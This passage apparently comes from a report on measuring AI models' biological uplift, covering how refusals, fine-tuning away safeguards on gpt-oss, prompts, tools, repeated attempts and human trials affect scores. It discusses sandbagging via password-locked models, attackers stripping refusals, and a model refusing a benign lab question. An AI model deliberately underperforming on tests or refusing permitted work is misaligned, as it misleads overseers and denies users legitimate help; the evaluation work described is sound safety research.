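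Outside testers usually can't see what changed. In Wintermute's study, most refusals came from the provider's filters, before the agent began to reason about the task. Testers should record the active safeguards, which McCaslin and colleagues' checklist already covers, as well as the date and whether each refusal came from a classifier or the model. They should also run any comparison models at about the same time.

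Low scores from the public product are ambiguous, but high scores are easier to interpret because they show an ability that users can access with all the safeguards on.

Access to a version without classifiers solves part of the problem. OpenAI gave SecureBio a week with two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 and switched off the biology filter. The model still refused so often on most of the ABLE tasks that SecureBio could conclude little about its ability on them. Three specialists also spent about 22 hours talking with the models. In two of the specialists' fields, repeated refusals made it hard to establish the full extent of the models' knowledge.

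Switching off the filter also meant that GPT-5.5's refusals could not be fairly compared with GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.5 refused fewer of BioTIER's hazardous prompts, but GPT-5.4 was tested with its classifiers on. SecureBio rightly declined to conclude that GPT-5.5 would be less cautious in use. Outside testers who want to measure a model's ability need a helpful-only version, which they can get only if the developer agrees.

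### Why OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss before releasing it

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learned in training. They can then run the model on their own computers and alter it. Classifiers on the developer's servers don't protect these copies.

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that attackers could train the models to stop refusing requests or to be better at causing harm. OpenAI could not add safeguards or withdraw access after release. Wallace and colleagues point out that developers of recent open models had estimated possible harms from how often the model refused unsafe prompts. They argue that this tests the wrong version, because a determined attacker would modify the model.

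They therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and tested it before release. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. The comparison included:

- gpt-oss as OpenAI planned to release it, and a version with only the refusals removed;
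- the helpful-only version of o3;
- three open-weight models from other developers, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking;
- human experts, on tests where a baseline existed.

The largest change was on a set of long written questions about biological threats. The ordinary version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused them all, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. An evaluator who tested only the ordinary version and counted refusals as failures would have reported that the model had no ability to answer these questions.

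Fine-tuning helped less with finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On an open-answer version of ProtocolQA, every model scored below the median expert's 42% and below a higher baseline of 54%. In the model card, OpenAI calls the 54% a consensus of experts, while Wallace and colleagues call it the 80th percentile, so it is unclear what that figure represents. All the models also scored below the expert threshold on a new troubleshooting test, whose questions came from procedures that specialists had used and that weren't available online.

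The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and letting the model browse the web. Much of that gain would therefore probably have been available to an attacker with much less money than Wallace and colleagues assumed.

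OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold, which a model reaches if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was also below the threshold. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that doing so would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

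### Objections to the gpt-oss study

Outsiders can't fully check the finding that gpt-oss was below the High threshold, because OpenAI hasn't published the scores that would put a model above it. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods before the release and asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it didn't share them or the reasons for them.

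This matters because the result was fairly close. METR notes that o3 had already passed the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA. The result therefore depended heavily on a test that Ho and Berg consider much less informative about risk than the VCT. One reviewer recommended that OpenAI drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds, but OpenAI kept it because it measured the ability to detect errors, which the company's other tests did not.

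METR made 17 recommendations to OpenAI and considered six urgent. METR says OpenAI carried out eight, including five of the urgent ones, while OpenAI says it carried out nine. For example, METR asked OpenAI to separate failures caused by refusals from failures caused by a lack of ability, and OpenAI added results for the version of the model with only its refusals removed.

OpenAI limited METR's review to suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR didn't assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over METR's published account. METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

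OpenAI's threat model leaves out at least one plausible case. A well-funded biology company could retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate reasons and publish the result, which someone else could then misuse. METR notes this omission.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached gpt-oss's full ability, because their training data were limited and their software was simple. This weakens the claim that no attacker of the assumed kind could take the model past the High threshold. It weakens the comparison with other open models less, because the team did not fine-tune those models and, on OpenAI's own tests, ran them without web browsing. gpt-oss was therefore probably tested closer to its full ability than the other models were, which would tend to exaggerate any danger it added. However, gpt-oss was clearly ahead of the other open models on the new troubleshooting test,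 with or without fine-tuning.

A more basic weakness of comparing new models with existing ones, which Wallace and colleagues also raise, is that small increases add up. If every new open model scores three points higher than the last, each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, but after ten releases the best open model will score 30 points higher. Developers therefore also need a fixed limit that doesn't rise as other models improve.

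### Open models in 2026

Of the open-weight models tested on BioTIER, gpt-oss-120b refused the most hazardous prompts, at 47.1%. GLM 5.2 refused 33.4%, and Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each refused less than 30%. These rates are for the models as downloaded. Even a much higher rate would offer little protection against someone who can train the model to stop refusing, so evaluators need to know what it can do after that training.

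There is much less public evidence about that. Marshall and colleagues' examples of developers' own biosecurity assessments all concern closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They give none from Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba's Qwen team, whose open models they tested, though these companies may have done some. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives WMDP scores for four open models, but these are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could add. For the leading open models of 2026, developers should publish at least a helpful-only score and a score after fine-tuning, with a description of the attacker they had in mind.

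SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models lead open ones by only about four months. If that is right, strict refusals in a closed model give limited protection once a comparable open model is available. This estimate is based on general capabilities, so the gap in hazardous biology could be larger or smaller.

A test of public products could rank a stronger model last if that model refuses to answer. In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, Constantinides and Quick (2026) gave several models a benign question about preparing patient samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models answered, and Quick, a molecular biologist, graded their reports between 60% and 85%, against 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. This was one question with one expert grader, so it can't establish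 that the models are equally capable.

An attacker can also use more than one model. One reviewer of the gpt-oss study suggested measuring how well an open model could fill in when a closed model refuses. OpenAI declined because its closed models had refused few of the harmless proxy questions, so the exercise would have shown little. That objection is reasonable for the proxy questions, but closed models refuse hazardous questions much more often, so the combined score on those could be well above what either model would achieve in separate public tests.

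### Models that underperform on purpose

A model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and removing its refusals would not necessarily reveal this. Fine-tuning is one possible check. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and then tried to recover it without the password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality examples was often enough. It was less reliable without them, and they may be hard to obtain if the model is better at the task than the people writing them. A model that hid an ability without such training might also be harder to catch. A large improvement after fine-tuning is ambiguous too, since the fine-tuning may have taught the model something new.

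## How prompts, tools and repeated attempts change the score

After choosing a version of the model, testers must decide which elicitation methods to use. The same method can raise the score a lot on one test and hardly at all on another.

The AI Security Institute runs experiments to test elicitation methods. Under its protocol, researchers set a baseline, run a small pilot and fix obvious failures before they draw conclusions about a model. They also record the methods that didn't help, so that other teams don't repeat the work. The institute describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and says that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. Testers therefore can't assume that the best prompt for last year's model will be the best for this year's.

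### Where the "five to twenty times" figure comes from

The institute's claim that elicitation can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would probably comes from Epoch AI's web page *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, which has almost the same wording. The page summarises a paper of the same title by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023).

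The paper converts improvements on different tests into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose developers train a model with an amount of computing power *C*, and a new technique raises its score. If a model without the technique would need an amount *C′* to reach the same score, the gain is

*C′ / C*

One research team had a small model write 100 solutions to each of a set of mathematical word problems, and trained a second model to pick the best one. Together, the two models beat a model trained with about 26 times as much computing power, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26-fold.

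Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Several of the techniques involve further training, which is not on the institute's list of prompts, tools and scaffolds.

The figure is also old and comes from tests unrelated to biological weapons. Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on published results for models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, mostly on mathematics, programming and general knowledge. They warn that people who invent a technique tend to publish the tests on which it does best. Their estimates for step-by-step reasoning were also much lower when they used data from a different family of models.

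*Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, a later attempt to project these gains, concludes that the data are insufficient. It calls for experiments on how well the techniques combine and for direct tests on benchmarks of dangerous capabilities. The 2023 paper is good evidence that cheap techniques could make a large difference to the models of that time, but a developer can't use it to work out how large a safety margin to leave around a biology score in 2026.

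### Prompts and thinking time

The cheapest technique is to put a few solved examples in the prompt to show the model what kind of answer the testers want. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this improved performance on one set of language tests as much as a more than 26-fold increase in training compute would, with smaller gains on other tests. With the longer prompts, each answer took roughly five to fifty times as much compute.

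Worked examples have to be correct and similar to the task, so a specialist can write better ones than a beginner. They also must not reveal answers to the test questions.

Another technique is to ask the model to reason step by step before it answers. Davidson and colleagues estimate that on many benchmarks this improves performance as much as a more than ninefold increase in training compute would, with larger models benefiting more. In biology, Justen (2025) found in *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* that it did not substantially improve scores over asking the question alone. He tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, running each of eight benchmarks ten times. The benchmarks included the text-only questions from the VCT, the biology questions from WMDP, and LAB-Bench's questions on cloning DNA.

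Justen found that scores typically rose when he used the extended-reasoning features of OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which let a model work on a problem for longer before answering. Developers train such models to reason without being asked, which probably explains why telling a model to do so now adds little.

Extra time can help a model combine facts it knows or check its own calculations, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. The best reasoning setting also depends on what the testers want to know. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* explains that the company runs safety evaluations, such as those for disallowed content, at the lowest reasoning settings because these represent the vast majority of use. That is sensible for measuring ordinary behaviour, but it would be a poor way to find the limits of what a patient attacker could get. SecureBio used a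 very high reasoning setting for its written tests of GPT-5.5.

Testers who compare models also have to choose between giving every model the same prompt and finding the best prompt for each. Suppose model A scores 50% and model B scores 40% with a shared prompt, but A reaches 52% and B reaches 58% with prompts written for them. The shared prompt shows which model does better under one set of instructions, while using the best prompt for each comes closer to showing which is more capable.

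*Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends always grading different models in the same way. It lets testers vary the prompts to find out what each model can do. It also warns about overfitting, where testers adjust a prompt so closely to one set of questions that the improvement disappears on others. Testers can avoid this by developing the prompt on one set of questions and measuring the score on another.

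### Search, code and agents

Web search gives a model facts that are missing from its training or too obscure for it to recall reliably. Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of more than 13 on a question-answering test for an early model that OpenAI trained to browse. In the gpt-oss study, browsing was one of the two changes that produced most of the improvement in biology.

Search can also inflate a score if the model finds the test's answers online. A model can also find the right paper but misread it. SecureBio's specialists found GPT-5.5 making claims that the paper it cited did not support. When an evaluation gives the model web access, the comparison group should have it too. Otherwise, the result mixes help from the model with help from the internet.

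Code execution lets a model calculate, process data and check whether a program runs, but it also creates new ways to fail. On the laboratory-related computer tasks in ABC-Bench, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 reasoned well about the biology but sometimes made simple mistakes, such as submitting a Python script with the wrong indentation. The model might fix the script if the test setup returned the error message, but a setup that rejects the script would record a failure. Testers who read only the final scores could then mistake a formatting error for a gap in the model's knowledge of biology.

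Agents combine these tools with memory and repeated steps. The clearest measurements of what a better scaffold adds come from programming and computer security. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares leading models that have only a basic scaffold with agents that use the best scaffolds built by outside developers. On SWE-bench, a set of software engineering problems, the better scaffolds increased the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024. The gap has since narrowed, perhaps because newer models need less help or because the test has become too easy to show a difference.

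The institute also spent two weeks improving one model's scaffold for computer security tasks. It rewrote the model's instructions and improved its access to tools, and the success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points. The new scaffold could also reach a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text processing the unoptimised version needed, so elicitation can reduce the processing a model needs as well as raise its success rate. It is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to new tasks, because the report says the team tuned the scaffold on a separate set of development tasks but also describes the tasks on which the score rose as a development set.

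A scaffold may add little to a test that only asks for knowledge. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives a score of 68% on World Class Bio with Codex, OpenAI's agent software, and about 68% without it. This is unsurprising, because the model doesn't have to build or run anything to answer the questions. Scaffolds could still matter for biology tasks that do require this.

### Biological design with software tools

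Design work gives a model more opportunity to use tools. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether agents with web search and software for handling biological data could design plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists routinely use in genetic engineering. The agents could find the DNA sequences they needed in online databases, even without being told which sequences to look for or where.

The models still struggled to complete a design from start to finish. For example, they put the pieces in the wrong order. The institute nevertheless thinks agents might shorten this work from weeks to days. These results cover models released up to October 2025. The report says the results may understate the models' abilities because the institute often couldn't train the models further, didn't give them the maximum reasoning time, and didn't always build a scaffold for the task.

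Specialised biology software could help with steps that a language model does badly by itself. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) uses "AI-enabled biological tools" broadly, to include models trained on biological data, analysis programs and parts of automated laboratory workflows. On the nine protein-design tasks in SecureBio's ABLE benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol matched or beat every earlier model on each task it attempted, but it refused the high-level planning.

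ABLE scores the tasks separately and supplies prepared material for some of them. An agent could therefore do well on most tasks and still fail at the whole project.

Evaluators might test an agent without the specialised software to measure how much the software contributes. The results are becoming harder to interpret because the agent may be able to rebuild the missing tool. In SecureBio's ReproBAIT benchmark, an agent has to reproduce a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' published performance.

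### Proteins designed by GPT-6

A general model may also do part of the specialised tool's work itself. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's models could design new protein shapes and sequences using only reasoning and ordinary code. A protein is a chain of amino acids whose order, called the sequence, helps determine the shape the chain folds into. Designers usually use one specialised model to generate a shape and another to find a sequence that will fold into it.

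OpenAI gave a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 the structures of five medically relevant proteins and asked for small proteins that would attach to them. GPT-6.2 wrote code that generated their shapes. A specialised model then proposed the sequences, and others helped select which designs to make. OpenAI's research partner, Onava, tested 322 of the designs in a laboratory.

According to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), 35 of the 322 protein designs attached to their targets, or about 11%. Of these, 18 were for one target and only one was for another. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported higher success rates, but OpenAI points out that such rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the designs before testing and how they define attachment.

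In other experiments, GPT-6.2 proposed the sequences itself. For small proteins whose shapes were already known, 75 of 88 designs attached to one target, but only 8 of 59 attached to another. For three new shapes, 14 of 107 designs attached. When OpenAI asked the model to redesign the target-binding parts of six small antibodies, 128 of 182 designs still attached. This last result is less impressive than it looks because the model started from antibodies that already worked.

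The results of the computer tests were also mixed. In a test of building proteins around required features, 43.7% of an unreleased OpenAI model's designs met the criteria, against 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. But GPT-6.2's designs for small binding proteins scored slightly below RFdiffusion's. OpenAI's internal model was poor at predicting a protein's complete structure from its sequence. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*, it averaged 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while a specialised model scored 0.93.

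These results support the claim that GPT-6, a general model, can do several steps of protein design for which researchers previously needed specialised software. The laboratory work still used specialised models to select candidates, and OpenAI accepts that it hasn't shown a complete design process without them. All the figures come from OpenAI, and other scientists have yet to review the preprint formally. Attaching to a medical target is only one property of a useful protein, and success at it gives little evidence about whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

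Some scientists suspect that language models partly reproduce examples from their training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, which summarises coverage in *Nature*. OpenAI replies that GPT-6.2 proposed two sequences for one new shape that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of attaching. This makes simple copying less likely, but two sequences are too few to settle the question.

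The ability to design proteins may not be limited to closed models either. An earlier preprint, *General-Purpose Large Language Models, such as DeepSeek V3.2, Have Evolved Protein Design*, explored protein engineering with an open-weight model that had no specialised biological training. Testers can no longer assume that a general model has little ability to design proteins without biology software. They should test the model with general code tools alone and then add the specialised software, because a single score for the full combination doesn't show what each part contributed.

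### Counting the best of several attempts

Evaluators repeat tests either to measure a model's success rate more precisely or to give it several chances to succeed. The AI Security Institute usually runs each task ten times and reports the average success rate, which estimates how often a single attempt succeeds. Other evaluators count a question as solved if any attempt is right, which can greatly raise the score.

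Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* of being right and the attempts are independent. The chance that one attempt fails is *1 − p*, and the chance that all *k* attempts fail is *(1 − p)^k*. The chance that at least one is right is therefore

*1 − (1 − p)^k*

If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 20% and the model gets *k* = 10 attempts, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The chance of at least one right answer is therefore about 89%.

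The user gets the full benefit only if they can tell which answer is right. On average, two of the ten answers will be right and eight wrong. A user who can't tell them apart and picks one at random still has a 20% chance of success. If the user can reject half the wrong answers without rejecting a right one, the chance rises to about 33%, still far below the 89% chance that at least one of the ten is right.

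The formula also exaggerates the gain if testers apply it to an average score, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of success on half the questions and no chance on the rest. Its average for a single attempt is still 20%, but after ten attempts it will have solved only about 50% of them. If it always solves the same 20% of questions and always fails the rest, repeated attempts add nothing. Testers should instead measure the success rate on each question.

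In majority voting, the model answers a question several times and submits its most common answer, so the user doesn't need to recognise the right one. This works well only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong answer. The table shows the effect of voting over 11 independent attempts at a yes-or-no question.

| Chance that one attempt is right | At least one of 11 is right | Majority of 11 is right |
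|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91% | 1% |
| 40% | 99.6% | 25% |
| 60% | over 99.9% | 75% |

If a model gives the right answer in 20% of its attempts, voting cuts its chance of being marked correct to almost zero, while the "at least one" score is very high. Voting can do better on open questions, where the right answer may still be the most common if the model's mistakes are spread over dozens of different answers.

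Software can sometimes select among the attempts. Davidson and colleagues describe a programming system that generated huge numbers of solutions and discarded those that failed sample tests. A small version given a million attempts per problem beat one trained with about 100 times as much computing power but given only a thousand attempts. Programming suits this method because a computer can check a solution quickly.

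Laboratory work is harder to check. In OpenAI's protein study, the experiments identified the successful designs, so nobody had to recognise them in advance. If each design has an 11% chance of success, a team that tests 20 independent designs has about a 90% chance of at least one success. But each test takes materials, equipment and skill, and results varied so much across the five targets that one average rate won't apply to every project. An "at least one" score is most relevant to an attacker who has the resources to check many answers, while the single-attempt rate is a better guide for a novice who will act on the first plausible one.

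### What specialists add by questioning a model

In expert red-teaming, specialists talk to the model and change their questions as they learn what it can do. They can supply relevant context and break a large problem into smaller ones. They can also continue past wrong answers because they notice mistakes that a beginner would accept.

The three specialists who tested GPT-5.5 for SecureBio had a combined 36 years of laboratory experience. In one exercise, a specialist gave the model a set of samples and a research aim and asked it to propose experiments. Its proposals largely matched a study that researchers had carried out but not published. This is stronger evidence of reasoning than a correct answer to a question from a published paper, because the model is unlikely to have seen the study. But it is only one example, and the specialist had already chosen the samples and the aim.

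Expert supervision also mattered in the same conversations. When GPT-5.5 misread a publication, it repeated and reinforced the false conclusion in later answers until the specialist pointed out the error. SecureBio reached a similar view after testing a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks, but they still had to make up for its limits in judgement and perspective.

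In April 2026, *The New York Times* reported on biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies. According to a summary of the article by the news site SFist, David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said one chatbot gave him harmful planning advice. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he said. The company added safeguards after his test, but he considered them insufficient. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, said some chatbots had produced detailed answers that combined scientific knowledge with strategic planning, and other researchers confirmed this.

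Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the outputs reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm, though they acknowledged continuing risks. Relman's account is still worrying because, even when the information is public, a model can help by finding scattered pieces, selecting the relevant ones and suggesting questions that the user wouldn't have thought to ask.

But his account doesn't establish how much uplift the chatbot would give. Readers can't check whether the advice was correct, since publishing it could be dangerous. They also don't know how many conversations produced nothing useful, or what the same person could have found with a search engine in the same time. Relman and Esvelt could judge the answers because they are experts, but a novice might not be able to recognize the good advice or carry it out. Other experts told the newspaper that a biological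 attack would still require significant expertise.

A specialist's account of a conversation with a model is most useful for finding abilities that a fixed test doesn't cover. Evaluators can then turn each finding into a set of tasks, have specialists who weren't involved in the conversation grade the answers, and compare the results with those of people using only the internet. They should also record how much the specialist helped the model.

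### What testers should report about a setup

To interpret a score, readers need to know which version of the model was tested and how. SecureBio reported 53.2% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on World Class Bio in April 2026. Its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes that model's 68% as about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies about 59% for GPT-5.5. The launched version may have been better than the pre-release version, or SecureBio may have used a different reasoning setting or scaffold. Without knowing which, readers can't tell how much of the difference between the two GPT-5.5 scores comes from the model.

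The checklist from McCaslin and colleagues asks developers to state how many times they ran the test, to give both representative scores and their uncertainty, and to report results under alternative conditions. For uplift evaluations, the most useful details are these:

| What to report | What it lets the reader judge |
|---|---|
| Prompts, worked examples and who wrote them | How much expert knowledge the testers supplied |
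| Reasoning setting and limits on time or computing | Whether a more patient user might get a higher score |
| Tools, internet access and scaffold | Which abilities came from the model and which from the software around it |
| Number of attempts and the rule for choosing an answer | Whether the score is an average, a vote or the best of many |
| Setups the testers tried and rejected | How hard they searched, and whether the best score might be partly luck |
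| Human corrections during the test | How much of the result a beginner could reproduce |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also advises testers who adjust a setup as they go to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. If publishing the prompts would be hazardous, testers can still state how many they tried and how much the best one improved the score.

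Testers should publish at least two scores, one from a plain prompt and one from the strongest setup they found, with the cost and expertise each required. If the scores differ widely, the result depends heavily on the user's skill. A small difference is harder to interpret because the model may already have been near its limit or the testers may have missed the method that works.

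## Controlled trials in which people use a model on written tasks

A specialist who has an impressive conversation with a model can't easily tell how much they would have found without it, so a controlled trial compares people who have a model with people who don't. Researchers randomly assign some participants to use a model and the internet, and the rest, the control arm, to use only the internet. If participants chose for themselves, the more skilled ones might all pick the model and make it look more useful than it is. Everyone writes answers or plans, and specialists grade them, ideally without knowing who had a model.

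The simplest estimate of uplift is the difference between the two groups' average scores. The standard error describes roughly how far chance is likely to push this estimate from the true value:

*√(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)*

Here *n₁* and *n₀* are the numbers of participants with and without the model, and *s₁* and *s₀* measure how much scores vary within each group. Halving the error takes four times as many participants. This is a problem because trials are expensive and more people learn about biological threats in each one.

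Participants know whether they have a model, so researchers can hide this only from the graders, who may still guess. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, answers from people with models were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists. A grader who recognises that style might mark it more generously or more harshly. This could affect scores for plans that specialists judge as a whole, but it hardly matters for questions with a fixed answer key.

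### RAND's trial with the models of 2023

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an early trial at RAND. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers and wrote plans for four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others had the internet plus a model, which the report calls LLM A for one team and LLM B for the other. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone used to working with language models.

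Four biology specialists and four security specialists scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored alone, met for two days to discuss their disagreements, and then scored again. In their main text, Mouton and colleagues don't mention whether these specialists knew which teams had used a model. The final measure, called viability, combined the average biological score *b* with the average operational score *o*:

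*viability = √(b × o)*

A plan that scores 3 on both halves has a viability of 3, but a plan that scores 5 on one half and 1 on the other has a viability of only 2.2, because an attack fails if either half is hopeless.

Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, teams with LLM A averaged 3.64, and teams with LLM B averaged 2.96. Overall, teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower than teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, so if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. No plan came close to being satisfactory.

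Mouton and colleagues conclude that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of summer 2023. The low scores support this, but the comparison between groups is much less informative. The published team scores give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points for the models' effect, so the models could have made plans noticeably worse or somewhat better. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that the trial could detect only differences of about one point, and estimate that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take ten times as many teams. The usual formula gives about sixteen times as many, or nearly 200 teams.

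With only four internet-only control teams, one team could also shift the result. The control team in the fourth scenario spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise and scored the lowest of the four.

LLM A refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to ordinary searching. LLM B answered more freely, but its teams had to spend time checking the answers. RAND did not test versions without safeguards, so the trial measured only what the models offered with safeguards on.

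RAND also added three teams outside the main comparison, all working on the same scenario with a model. Two had relevant operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was highly experienced with language models and got the highest score of all, 5.24. That score is a little generous, because only four specialists graded the plan and they skipped the discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Judging from the chat logs, the team seems to have done well mainly by reading scientific papers carefully. Mouton and colleagues conclude that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had a model.

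### OpenAI's trial with a research-only GPT-4

In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), the participants worked alone. Fifty were experts with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet.

The experts used a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered hazardous questions directly, while the students used the standard version. Some students spent a lot of time trying to get around its safeguards. About 10% of student conversations contained a refusal or technical error, compared with about 1% of expert conversations. The trial therefore can't show whether experts gained more because of their expertise or because they had a less restricted model.

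Each participant completed five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Each task concerned a different biological agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a working plan. The biosecurity company Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and the marking scheme. One of its specialists graded the answers, another confirmed the grades, and a model checked them. The human graders didn't know who had used GPT-4.

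On an accuracy scale of 1 to 10, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Completeness, which measured whether answers included the practical details, rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI cautions that some of the gain in completeness may reflect how much people wrote down, because a model lists every detail, while someone searching the web may find a detail and not record it. GPT-4 didn't make participants faster or lead them to more innovative answers.

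The accuracy scale probably hid some differences, because a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in the same part of the task. Someone who made one early mistake could therefore score about the same as someone who knew nothing, as Walsh (2024) points out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. This scoring is reasonable if the attacker can't recover from the mistake, but a real attacker might notice it and try again.

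### The dispute over statistical significance

OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant. It ran a separate test for each combination of five measures, five tasks and two types of participant, which makes 50 tests. Even if GPT-4 had no effect, two or three of them would be expected to be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold by chance.

To guard against this, OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests:

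*corrected threshold = 0.05 / m*

After correcting for 50 comparisons (*m* = 50), a difference is statistically significant only if its p-value is below 0.001. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure, without the correction.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argues that this single test was the right one. The correction is meant for researchers who try many unrelated comparisons and report whichever looks interesting, but OpenAI had one obvious question, whether a model makes people more accurate. Marcus thinks the correction led the company to under-report a risk, probably by accident.

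He is right that 50 separate tests were a poor way to answer that question. With 25 people in each group, an uncorrected test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread between people's scores). For the same chance at a threshold of 0.001, the effect would have to be more than 1.1 standard deviations. A developer that wants early warning of danger should worry more about missing a real effect than about a false alarm, and OpenAI makes the same point in its discussion.

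Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. He notes that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached a high accuracy score with GPT-4 than without it, and compares this to five coins all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same experts did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to include a few stronger biologists, they would have raised its scores on every task, so the five results are not independent.

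He also points out that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the high score, against one of the 25 without it. This fourfold difference could be due to chance. If the model made no difference and five experts succeeded anyway, at least four of them would be in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. A chance result is even more likely when the task is chosen because it is the most striking of the five.

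GPT-4 probably helped experts answer somewhat more accurately, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The lack of statistical significance doesn't show that there was no benefit. Marcus recommends repeating the trial with more experts and a single statistical test that the researchers choose in advance. This would resolve most of the dispute, because nobody could pick the test that gave the answer they preferred.

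### Why the two early results can't be compared directly

The RAND and OpenAI trials differed in almost everything that affects the result, so RAND's finding of no uplift and OpenAI's finding of a little do not imply that the truth is somewhere in between. RAND's teams spent weeks on an open-ended plan, and their members could make up for each other's weaknesses. OpenAI's participants answered specific questions alone in a session of up to five hours. The RAND teams with LLM A also struggled with refusals, which OpenAI's experts rarely encountered.

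The two studies' scores also measure different things. RAND's score reflects an overall judgement of whether an attack would work, while OpenAI's reflects how many of the key steps a participant wrote down. GPT-4 could help someone recall more steps without making a complete plan any more likely to succeed.

Walsh argues that RAND and OpenAI both overstated their findings. RAND's trial tested planning and OpenAI's tested access to information, but neither tested whether anyone could make a weapon. He also criticises RAND for not naming its models, because readers can't tell whether the result should apply to other models. RAND withheld the names to avoid giving a misleading impression of any one model's risk, but as a result nobody can repeat the trial.

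### Eight sets of tasks for 57 novices

A 2026 trial by Zhang and colleagues used models from 2025 and covered far more tasks. The researchers recruited 57 novices and used eight sets of tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. The available models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the trial, Claude Opus 4.

The trial combined two trials with different designs. Forty-seven people with scientific or technical backgrounds did the longer computer-based tasks, usually one each, either with or without models. The other ten, who mostly had backgrounds such as English, psychology and film, answered nearly all the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models.

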